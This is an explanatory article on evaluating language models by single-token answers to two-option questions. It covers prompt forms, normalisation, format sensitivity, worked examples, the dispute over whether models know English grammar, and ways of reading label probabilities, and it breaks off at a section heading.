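# Scoring language models on two-option questions by a single answer token

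## What a single-token score on a two-option question is

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. One common way to test a model is to ask it questions with exactly two permitted answers and read each choice from a single piece of output, such as "A" or "Yes". The score is the percentage of questions on which the model chooses the answer marked correct. People use these scores to rank models, and often to argue about what a model can do. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write that accuracy on multiple-choice questions can be a useful proxy for a model's reasoning ability and factual knowledge. How good a proxy it is depends on many small decisions, most of which can't be seen in the final percentage.

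### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and produces text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

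Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write a longer text, the program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A single-token test needs only the first run of the model.

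Software usually reports the logarithm of each probability, called the log probability. In the toy case, "all" has a log probability of about −0.82 and "that" about −2.53; a value closer to zero means a more probable token. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a long text is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Softmax divides every token's value by the same total, so the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. A tester choosing between two answer tokens will therefore get the same result from logits, probabilities or log probabilities.

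### Base models and instruction-trained models

The same question can need a different prompt (the text the tester gives the model) depending on how the developer trained the model. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. If that text looks like an exam paper and stops right after "Answer:", a letter is a likely next token, which is why many test prompts stop there.

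An instruction-trained model has been further trained on instructions paired with good responses, and usually then on people's preferences between responses. Its input is formatted as a conversation, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) gives a typical prompt for such a model. The prompt opens with an instruction to return only the answer, without reasoning or explanation. The user's turn then contains the question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The first token after that marker is the answer token, the only token the tester uses to determine the model's choice.

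The instruction to give only the answer matters because a model trained for conversation may well start with a sentence. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read the responses of eight small instruction-trained models, then compared those readings with the choices given by the probabilities of the labels (the symbols or words that stand for the options, such as A). They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Kappa was 94.1 when the prompt fixed the answer format and 74.7 when it left the format open.

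### One question from prompt to score

Here is a complete prompt for a base model, with an invented question:

```
Lena is older than Omar. Omar is older than Priya.
Question: Who is the youngest of the three?
A. Omar
B. Priya
Answer:
```

Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.62 as the next token and "A" a probability of 0.31. The other 0.07 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, such as "The", "Priya" and a line break. The log probabilities are −0.48 for B and −1.17 for A. B's is higher, so B is the model's choice. The answer key also has B, so the question counts as right.

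A tester can report how strongly the model favoured B with either of two numbers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes the raw probability, here 0.62, from the probability within the set of labels, which is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.31), or about 0.67. The second number excludes the probability the model gave to tokens that are not labels. Single letters suit this method because each is usually exactly one token, as A to J were in every main tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) in the same paper.

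Accuracy is then just a count. Four questions might come out like this:

| Question | Probability of A | Probability of B | Choice | Answer key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | B | B | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.09 | A | A | 1 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.47 | A | B | 0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.85 | B | B | 1 |

Three of the four answers are right, so accuracy is 75%. Question 3 was almost a tie, but it counts the same as a confident mistake. Accuracy does not include the margins, but anyone who saved the probabilities can still compute them.

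### Why testers use it

The main attraction of a single-token score is that nobody has to grade any text. A free answer can be correct in many wordings, usually too many to list. With two labelled options, only one token is correct, so grading only requires comparing two characters. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) would like the field to move away from multiple choice, but in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* they still describe its grading as "fast, objective, and easy to automate".

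A single-token score is also very cheap to run. One pass of the model over the prompt gives the probability of every possible next token (*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024), so the model doesn't have to write anything. Chandak and colleagues prefer to show the model the question without options, let it write an answer, and have a second model check whether that answer matches a reference. They found that this costs no more in practice than running a multiple-choice benchmark, which weakens the usual argument from cost. A single-token score should still cost less than either generating a written answer or having a second model check one.

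The third reason is that the probability tells a tester which option the model chose and by how much. The tester can later check whether swapping the options or rewording the question changed the probability, even where the choice stayed the same. For base models, answers with a probability of 0.9 are often right about nine times in ten, but for instruction-trained models that reading can be badly off. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 15 models, including base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral 7B, which had nearly the same accuracy (60.3% and 60.1%) on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. But the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual rate of correct answers was about half a percentage point for the base version and 12 points for the instruction-trained one. For Gemma 3 4B, the gap rose from under 2 points to 20, while for Llama 3.1 70B it rose only from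 about 1 point to 5, so the increase varies a lot between models.

The method needs log probabilities, which many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, could get them for only the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o and not at all from Gemini Flash 2.0 or Claude 3.5. For those last two models, a tester has to use the token that the model actually produces. The method also works only when the model answers immediately, because if it writes out its reasoning first, the first token of its output is no longer its answer.

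The method comes from few-shot testing, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared the likelihood of each possible answer and gave two-way tasks meaningful labels such as "True" and "False". Later that year, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues), which introduced MMLU, ended every prompt with "Answer:" and took the most probable of A, B, C and D as the prediction.

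Researchers still score models this way. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) limits the output to one token and turns the logits of the option letters into probabilities. Two-option tests are also in current use. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which revises a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, recommends its two-option version over the one with more options.

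### Chance level and the know-or-guess formula

The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% for a two-option question. A program that always answers A also gets 50% if A is correct on half of the questions. If A is correct on 60% of them, the program gets 60% without using the questions at all, so 50% is the wrong baseline for it.

So 75% is halfway between guessing and perfection, and there is an old formula that turns this into a statement about knowledge. Suppose the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. Its accuracy a is then

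a = k + (1 − k)/2

The right-hand side simplifies to (1 + k)/2, and solving for k gives

k = 2a − 1

An accuracy of 75% therefore implies k = 50%. On 100 questions, the model answered 50 from knowledge and guessed on the other 50, getting 25 of those right. An accuracy of 60% implies k = 20%, and 50% implies k = 0. Below 50% the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible. Either the guesses were unlucky or some answers came from something other than knowledge or fair guessing.

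Educational testers arrived at the same correction for human examinees. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) gives it as the number right minus W/(C − 1), where W is the number wrong and C is the number of options per question. With two options and no blanks, this is the number right minus the number wrong, so 75 right and 25 wrong gives 50, as before.

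The general version helps when comparing tests with different numbers of options. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU, where the chance level is 25%. After the correction, that score corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers. A model that knew the same share of answers on a two-option test would look much better, with a score of about 63%.

All of this assumes that a guess is equally likely to pick either option, regardless of what the options say. Frary calls this view of guessing "simplistic". Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls the idea that examinees either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Both were writing about people, but there are good reasons to doubt the assumption for language models too.

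The formula 2a − 1, where a is accuracy, can misstate how much a model knows when its knowledge is partial. If a model is never sure of anything but leans the right way on 70% of the questions, the formula gives 40% as the share of answers it knows, though it knows none of them outright. False beliefs also distort the result. If a model knows a share k of the answers, is confidently wrong on a share m and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k − m)/2, so 2a − 1 equals k − m instead of k. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a model that knows half of the answers and guesses on the other half from one that knows 70%, is confidently wrong on 20% and guesses on 10%, because both score 75%.

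When a model chooses its most probable label and the content of the question leaves the choice undecided, some other feature of the prompt determines the answer, so the model's "guess" isn't random. For example, the model may have a position preference, a tendency to choose the option printed first, or the one printed last, regardless of its content.

The formula also adds no information about which model is better. A model forced to pick A or B leaves nothing blank, and Frary points out that without blanks the corrected score only rescales the number right, so every ranking stays the same. k also doesn't estimate how many questions the model could answer without seeing the options. People can recognise answers they couldn't have produced, and models seem to do the same. Chandak and colleagues gave one model hard mathematics problems in both multiple-choice and free-answer form. Its accuracy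 was much higher on multiple choice, and in 85% of the cases where the two results disagreed, the multiple-choice answer was marked right and the free answer wrong. It seems best to treat k as a reminder of how much of a score guessing could explain, and to be wary of using it as a measurement.

The running example from here on is an invented test of 200 two-option questions like the one about Lena, Omar and Priya, all with the labels A and B. The tester asks each question twice, the second time with the options in the opposite order, which makes 200 swapped pairs, or 400 prompts. The correct option is A in 200 prompts and B in the other 200, so a program that always gives the same letter scores exactly 50%. Each question has four possible outcomes: right in both orders, right only when the correct option is A, right only when it is B, or wrong in both.

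## Choosing the form of the question and the layout of the prompt

The question about Lena, Omar and Priya had lettered options, but a tester could ask it in at least two other ways. The same model can score very differently depending on the format, even though guessing gets 50% in all of them.

### Three forms of one question

The original prompt is a labelled pair. It lists both options under the question, as "A. Omar" and "B. Priya", and the tester compares the probabilities of the labels "A" and "B".

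A yes/no question mentions only one of the options. The tester compares "Yes" with "No":

```
Lena is older than Omar. Omar is older than Priya.
Question: Is Priya the youngest of the three?
Answer:
```

In a comparison of continuations, the prompt lists no options. It stops just before the answer, and the tester has the model compute the probability of each possible ending, here "Omar" and "Priya":

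```
Lena is older than Omar. Omar is older than Priya.
The youngest of the three is
```

Some tests use no prompt and compare the probabilities of two complete sentences, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

With a labelled pair, the model has to identify Priya as the youngest and then produce the letter next to her name. A yes/no question removes the letter lookup, but it also gives the model no rival option to compare, so a general bias toward "Yes" or "No" can decide the close cases. Comparing continuations requires the least familiarity with tests, because the model only has to predict text, as it did in training. However, an ending can be probable for reasons unrelated to being right. For example, "Omar" occurs twice in the prompt and "Priya" once, which could make "Omar" the likelier next word regardless of who is youngest.

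The forms also differ in how many passes of the model they need. A labelled question takes one pass, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022). Continuations take one pass per option, or two with one of the usual corrections for wording. They also require the probability of text that the tester supplies, which rules out many commercial models.

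### Tying a letter to an option

Robinson and colleagues call the ability to connect a label with its option "multiple choice symbol binding", and found that some models are bad at it. They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and the most probable label was A. When they reversed the order, the most probable label was still A, which now stood for French beans.

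To compare models, they asked each question with the options in every possible order and computed the share of orders in which the model chose the option it picked most often. With two options there are two orders, so a question scores 1 if the model is consistent, meaning it chooses the same answer in both orders regardless of its position, and 0.5 if it isn't. In the invented test of 200 questions, the model is right in both orders on 110 and wrong in both on 10, so it is consistent on 120 questions and inconsistent on 80. The average score is (120 × 1 + 80 × 0.5)/200 = 0.80. This is less impressive than it looks, because flipping a coin for every prompt would give 0.75 on average.

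Robinson and colleagues ran seven models on 100 science questions with four options each, where the floor is 25%. Codex and the larger InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained further from GPT-3, kept to the same option far more often than the others. GPT-3 did about half as well, and GPT-2 was near the floor. Accuracy followed the same pattern. On StoryCloze, which asks for the better of two endings to a short story, GPT-3 scored 71% with labels and 76% with the best method for continuations, while Codex scored 97% with labels and 84% with continuations. The gap between the two models was therefore about three times as large with labels as with continuations.

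The same thing happens within the training of a single model. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) followed one base model through training and scored it on MMLU in both forms for *OLMES*, their proposed standard for running such tests. The labelled score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, but the continuation score was rising before then. They also scored 15 finished base models on a four-option science test. The weakest eight were near chance with labels but above chance with continuations, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with labels and 69.0% with continuations.

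Labels are not always better for strong models. The OLMES results include three two-option tests. On one of them, WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, the labelled form didn't give the higher score for any of the 15 models. On another, PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it did so only for Llama 3 70B. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) notes that continuations consistently outperform labels in some cases even for models that bind symbols well.

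*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats a labelled answer as a computation in two stages, in which the model selects an option and then ties it to a symbol. A model can therefore select the right option but give the wrong letter. A tester can check for this with trivial questions. For example, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses a prompt that states that corn is yellow and then asks what colour corn is, with four lettered options. A model that often fails such questions has trouble with the format, and its labelled score on harder questions will understate what it can work out.

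### Length and wording when the options are whole phrases

The log probability of a phrase is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Each term is zero or negative, so adding a token can never raise the total. Longer options therefore tend to score lower, as do options with unusual words.

Testers have several corrections, called normalisations. Write P(a | q) for the probability of option a after question q. Gu and colleagues compare four scores:

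- no normalisation: ln P(a | q)
- per token: ln P(a | q) divided by the number of tokens in a
- per character: ln P(a | q) divided by the number of characters in a
- relative to no question: ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | u), where u is a bare prompt such as "Answer:"

The last one measures how much the question raises the probability of the option, so it doesn't penalize a phrase for being generally rare. In an invented example, the question is what a plumber would use to loosen a nut, and the log probabilities without the question are −9.0 for the spoon and −14.0 for the wrench.

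| Ending | No normalisation | Per token | Per character | Relative to no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a spoon | −6.0 | −3.0 | −0.75 | 3.0 |
| an adjustable wrench | −7.5 | −2.5 | −0.36 | 6.5 |

The spoon wins without normalisation, and the wrench wins under all three corrections. (The character counts include the space before each phrase, as OLMES specifies.)

The choice of normalisation can matter as much as the choice of model. On the science test OpenBookQA, Robinson and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy as 35.0% with no normalisation, 46.8% after correcting for answer length and 57.4% after normalising by each answer's probability without the question. The model, questions and prompts were the same each time.

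No correction is best everywhere. Gu and colleagues found that dividing each option's score by its number of characters gave the highest accuracy for all 15 models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. On OpenBookQA, where the options often contain unexpected phrases, comparing each option's score with its score when the question is left out was best for all 15. A correction can also do harm. Dividing by characters slightly helps "yes" against "no" because "yes" is one letter longer. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) found that averaging over tokens lowered accuracy for every model they tested on pairs of sentences that differ by a single word ending. For Llama 3 on Chinese pairs, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 74.5%.

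The better solution is to put the two options earlier in the sentence and score an ending that is the same for both, as in WinoGrande. For the example about ages, the tester would compare the probability of "is the youngest of the three" after "Priya" with its probability after "Omar". The names' own probabilities and any difference in their length then don't affect the comparison.

### A dispute over grammar

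A disagreement about whether language models know English grammar shows how much can depend on the form of the question. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight grammatical phenomena. They asked each model about each sentence ten times, for 2,400 answers in all.

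Accuracy was 57.2% overall, and no model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The models answered yes 74.7% of the time. Text-davinci-003 answered yes 89.1% of the time and was 55.6% accurate, which means it answered yes to roughly 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. The models also often changed their answers when given the same sentence again. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences and were much more accurate on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

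Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retested the same sentences using minimal pairs. They wrote a partner for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, then checked which of the two the model gave the higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another ("the manuscript that the student who the catalog had confused was studying"). People were also below chance on centre embedding, at 47.1%. The difference in log probability within a pair also predicted how many people accepted a sentence, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude for the two models they analysed.

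They also repeated the original question with the instructions given to the human participants, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. The tilt toward yes disappeared for all but the oldest of four models. The two older models still scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants. Changing the answer words therefore removed one of the two main findings for text-davinci-003, but it didn't fix that model's low accuracy.

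Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people and models now faced different tests, because the people had judged sentences one at a time rather than in pairs. If probability tracks grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best possible cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the accuracies from the original yes/no question. They also disputed the handling of replies that ignored the C or N instruction, and suggested that the newer models might have seen the sentences online.

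*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) offers a good explanation for the cut-off result. It treats the probability of a sentence as the product of how likely anyone is to express that message and whether the sentence expresses it without an error. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. The two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same message, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar. Unrelated sentences differ so much in message that this outweighs the effect of grammar. In the paper's data, models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of pairs. Across the pooled sentences, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one was never above 75%, even with corrections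 for length and word frequency.

Newer evidence also indicates that a model can represent grammar separately from probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of base models, using ordinary sentences and scrambled versions of them. The classifier distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did, even for single sentences, but was worse at detecting implausible meanings. However, when a model answers a question, it may not use the information that the classifier found.

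*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) mostly sides with the reply by Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, arguing that the negative results need strong qualification. That seems right if the question is whether the models have picked up the grammatical patterns. Dentella and colleagues still have a point about behaviour, because people can judge a sentence on its own and the models they tested mostly couldn't. They anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the task, and replied that if any test can be dismissed as unsuitable for models, nobody can refute the claim of human-like ability. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether "knowing grammar" should mean having picked up the patterns or being able to judge a sentence on its own, and more accuracy figures won't settle it.

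### Asking for a judgement or measuring a probability

The reply to Dentella and colleagues drew on an earlier comparison by Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They ran four experiments on six models, and in each one they measured probabilities directly and also posed the same problem as a question in three wordings. One item gave "arrow" and "interview" as possible endings for "The archer released the", and the prompted version asked which of those words was more likely to come next.

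Direct measurement nearly always gave the best accuracy. For models that did better than chance, showing both sentences of a pair worked better than asking about each alone. The more a prompt differed from plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with those from direct measurement. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure on a prompted question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They used no worked examples or chat models.

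Ide and colleagues then tested larger models and got a more mixed answer. They put pairs from BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English minimal pairs, into all three forms. The results, in percent, are for base models and their instruction-trained versions:

| Model | Sentence probability | A or B | Yes or No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 79.6 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3, instruction-trained | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
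| Mixtral, base | 82.5 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral, instruction-trained | 82.3 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2, base | 80.4 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2, instruction-trained | 79.7 | 82.5 | 86.8 |

Prompting beats sentence probability in most rows, so the general advice to prefer direct measurement no longer holds for models like these. For the yes/no column, though, Ide and colleagues asked about each sentence separately and chose the one with the higher probability of "Yes", so it isn't a plain yes/no test. Leaning toward "Yes" on everything doesn't lower a model's score under this method. In the experiment by Dentella and colleagues, by contrast, text-davinci-003 had the strongest such leaning and got most of the ungrammatical sentences wrong. A tester who has two competing statements for each question can use the same method, but it needs a second prompt.

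The labelled form came first in these results only where the scores in the other two columns were weaker, and Ide and colleagues traced part of its poor performance to a preference for one of the letters. When testing whether a model knows something, it makes sense to run two forms and to be suspicious of a failure that appears in only one. The prompted form, including its faults, is the relevant one for predicting how a model will behave when people ask it for a choice.

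### Separators, capitals and other layout

After choosing the form of the question, the tester still has to choose the punctuation, spacing and capitals. For example, "Question:" could be "Q:" or "QUESTION -", and "A." could be "(A)". These choices can change the score even though they don't change the meaning.

The best-known measurements are in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023), which varied only formatting details and recorded the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. For Llama 2 70B, with 320 formats and one worked example, the median spread over 53 tasks was 17 points. The spread was at least 29 points on a quarter of the tasks, and the largest was 88. The median for GPT-3.5 was 6 points, but the comparison isn't exact because Sclar and colleagues had to score that model from its written output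 instead of from probabilities.

The median spread is more useful than the extremes people usually quote, and for models of that generation it was still larger than many of the reported differences between models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this literature, cites a gap of up to 76 points from the same work, but a maximum over tasks and formats poorly predicts results on one test with a sensible prompt. The spread can also only grow as a tester adds formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

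Results on newer models are uneven. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested combinations of label types and punctuation marks on questions about images. With one separator between the options, Gemma 3's accuracy stayed between 76.6% and 78.1% across 16 combinations. *Brittlebench* (2026) made larger changes, to words and surrounding context, and found drops for Claude Opus 4.5 comparable to those of models with public weights. Padding the prompt with extra text had relatively little effect on Claude. The drops show that a high average score doesn't guarantee stability, though this wasn't the same test as the 2023 experiment, because changing words can alter a question in ways that changing a colon can't.

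*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared several "wrappers", the fixed text a tester puts around each question, on 28 combinations of model and task. A wrapper that separated the parts of the prompt with delimiters did best most often, but in only 12 of the 28 combinations. The paper therefore recommends reporting results over several wrappers instead of looking for a single best one.

### Testing several features at once

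Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) used full-factorial experiments, which test every combination of settings, to vary four features: the order of the options, their labels, the framing of the question and whether the model had to justify its answer. If each feature has two settings, this design takes 16 versions of every question.

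Five experiments varied features of the prompt in similarity-judgment tasks given to GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. All of these features affected the answers. The models preferred certain positions and labels, and the strength of these preferences depended on the framing and on whether the prompt asked for a justification. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 but wasn't always better. A tester who measures a position preference under one wording therefore can't assume it will be the same under another.

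Announcing the work, Columbia Business School (2025) emphasised that models consistently favoured the first option and that pooling answers over differently worded prompts cancelled this out. Pooling works to the extent that the model's preferences under different prompts point in opposite directions. If the model favours the first option in every version, averaging leaves that preference in place, so the pool has to contain both orders of the options.

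The finding about order may already be out of date for the strongest models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested models as judges of text and found no position bias in any of its five language models from 2026. It did find position bias in eight "typed decision models", a different kind of system tested on the same task. Judging text is also a different task from answering questions that have a correct answer. It is still sensible to ask every question in both orders, since this takes little compute and shows whether the model has a position bias.

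### Worked examples and their labels

A prompt can include a few solved questions before the real one. These examples show the model what kind of answer should follow "Answer:", which is especially useful for a base model. In experiments by Robinson and colleagues, they also made models' answers more consistent when the order of the options changed, with a particularly large gain for GPT-3.

The examples in a prompt can influence which answer the model chooses as well as the format of its answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2021 finding that models favored the label that occurred most often in the examples, the labels of the most recent examples, and words that are common in general. If four of five examples have the answer A, some of the model's preference for A may come from the prompt.

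OLMES uses five examples per test, picked by hand from the training questions so that no label dominates. For a two-option test, an even number such as four or six is better, because five examples can't be split equally between A and B. The tester should also mix the order so that the last few examples don't all share a label. The examples must not come from the test questions. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that using more than five examples generally makes little difference to the score.

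In the OLMES layout, each prompt starts with "Question:" and ends with "Answer:". Two line breaks separate the examples, and nearly all tests have no general instruction. The options are labelled A, B and so on, with a space before each letter so that the model's tokenizer treats it the same way as the letter after "Answer:". The OLMES paper reports that small changes to the wording or examples within these rules have little effect on scores.

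The main benefit of OLMES is that two people who follow it run the same test. Before it, published scores for Mistral 7B on one science test ranged from 54.9% to 60.0%. OLMES gives 78.6%, largely because it allows the labelled form. It tests each model with both labels and continuations and reports the higher score. This is fair to weak models that can't handle labels, but it makes every model's score a little too high on average, because it picks the higher of two noisy scores.

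### Asking for one letter and nothing else

An instruction such as "Answer with A or B only" makes the output easy to read, and Molfese and colleagues found that it also keeps the label probabilities closer to the model's written answers. Ide and colleagues found in early runs that the models they tried often gave other output despite such an instruction, so they used software that restricted the output to A or B.

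The instruction also prevents the model from working through the problem in text. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four configurations of recent open models on 500 questions, comparing prompts that allowed only an answer with prompts that allowed a short rationale before a final line with the letter. On the science test ARC-Challenge, accuracy was substantially higher with the rationale.

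That change let the models reason first and also gave them a clearer place to put the answer, so fewer replies may have failed because of their format. The paper attributes the sensitivity to both. *Format Sensitivity Index* found that some wrappers raised accuracy even where the scoring program could already read nearly all of the replies, so readable output doesn't fully explain the gains.

A tester who reads label probabilities avoids most format failures, because they can compare A and B whatever else the model would have written. The model still answers without written reasoning, though. That is intended in a test of immediate answers, so the instruction to answer with only the label should stay, but the result isn't comparable with a score from a prompt that allowed reasoning. If a model reasons in hidden text before it replies, the instruction shortens only the visible part, so the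 tester has to turn off the hidden reasoning separately.

### What to fix before the run

Any choice that is still open when the scores come in is an opportunity to pick the more flattering result, even without meaning to. It helps to try out forms and layouts on a few dozen spare questions, settle on one, and leave those questions out of the test. For the invented test, the tester would write down the following before running any of the 400 prompts:

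- **Form:** labelled pairs, with A printed first and B second, and each question asked in both orders.
- **Prompt:** the exact text, including spaces and line breaks, any instruction, and the conversation markers if the model needs them.
- **Worked examples:** none, or a fixed set with equal numbers of A and B.
- **Choice rule:** the more probable of the two labels, and what happens in a tie. A test with continuations needs its normalisation here.
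- **Model settings:** the version, the numerical precision and whether hidden reasoning is off. Gu and colleagues warn that even the batch size or the type of processor can flip an answer when the two options are very close.
- **Alternative layouts:** two or three other versions of the prompt, which the tester will run and report whatever they show.

The alternative layouts should differ from the main one in ways that another competent tester might have chosen, such as "(A)" instead of "A." or a one-line instruction at the top. If accuracy is 75% with the main layout and 74% and 76% with the alternatives, layout is probably not a serious worry. If it is 75%, 61% and 80%, the tester should report all three and avoid any claim that depends on the 75% figure.

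## Reading the answer from one token

After running the model on the finished prompt, the tester has to turn its output into a choice of A or B. There are three main ways to do this. They agree on most prompts if the model answers with a bare letter, but can give very different results if it doesn't.

### Three ways to read a choice

The correct option in the question about Lena, Omar and Priya is B, but a model that tends to answer in full sentences might give "The" a probability of 0.50 as the next token, "B" 0.20 and "A" 0.10. The other 0.20 would be spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

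One way to read the answer is to compare the log probabilities of the two labels and choose the label with the higher one. Here "B" has −1.61 and "A" has −2.30, so the choice is B. The high probability of "The" does not affect the choice.

Another method is to have the model generate one token and check whether it is a label. Most tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Here that token is "The", so the tester gets no answer for this question. Checking the generated token also works with models whose log probabilities aren't available.

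The last way to read the answer is to constrain the output. Before the model generates its answer token, the software sets the logit of every token except "A" and "B" to minus infinity. Softmax then gives the other tokens zero probability and divides all the probability between "A" and "B" in the same ratio as before.

With greedy decoding, a constrained answer is the same as the answer from comparing labels if both use the same list of accepted tokens. The two can differ when a commercial service constrains the whole reply to a format such as `{"answer": "B"}`, because the letter then follows the opening of that format, which can shift the probabilities a little.

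### What two-label probabilities hide

Testers often renormalise, which means using the probability within the set of labels, as in the opening section, instead of the raw one. If P(A) and P(B) are the raw probabilities, the renormalised probability of B is

p(B) = P(B) / (P(A) + P(B))

or, starting from log probabilities,

p(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ln P(A) − ln P(B)))

For the model that tends to write sentences, this is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The model in the original version of the question, which gave B 0.62 and A 0.31, also gets 0.67, as would a third model that gave B 0.002 and A 0.001.

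The three models differ in their label mass, the total probability of all accepted forms of the two labels. It is 0.93 for the original model, 0.30 for the one that writes sentences and 0.003 for the third. Renormalising divides by label mass, so the result doesn't show this difference. The original model was almost certainly going to reply with a letter. The third was going to write something else, so the tester is comparing two tokens that it would hardly ever produce. That comparison may still reflect the question, but it may also reflect which letter is more common at the start of a sentence.

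There is no agreed minimum for label mass. It makes sense to save it for every prompt and report the median and the share of prompts below a fixed value, such as one half. It also helps to check which tokens have the rest of the probability. "The", or an asterisk that opens bold type, suggests a formatting habit that a clearer instruction might fix. "I" or "Sorry" could be the start of a refusal.

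Some services return only the most probable tokens, such as the top 20. If only one label is on the list, it is the model's choice, and the missing label is no more probable than the last token listed. If both are missing, the tester can't compare them but knows that their combined probability is low.

### Taking the likelier label or sampling

All of this assumes that the program takes the more probable option. It can instead sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. If a model gives the correct label a renormalised probability of 0.6 on every question in a test, it scores 100% when the program takes the more probable label and about 60% when the program samples.

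The gap is usually smaller, because sampling scores higher on questions where the model favours the wrong label. A correct label with a probability of 0.4 scores 0 if the tester takes the likelier label, but 0.4 on average with sampling. Taking the likelier label gave 75% accuracy on the four questions tabulated in the opening section. The renormalised probabilities of their correct labels are 0.67, 0.91, 0.49 and 0.88, so sampling between the two labels would give 73.5% on average. If the model could write any token and everything except the correct letter counted as wrong, the average would be 70.5%.

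Sampled scores also depend on the temperature, a number the software divides the logits by before softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31.

For most purposes, taking the more likely label is better than sampling, because it adds no random noise and doesn't depend on the temperature. Sampling is appropriate for measuring how often a product that samples will give users the right answer. It can also be the only option, because some companies no longer let customers change the temperature. A tester can then send each prompt many times and count how often each label appears, but this is slow. After 100 repeats, an estimate of 0.6 still has a standard error (its typical random error) of about 0.05.

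### The space before the label

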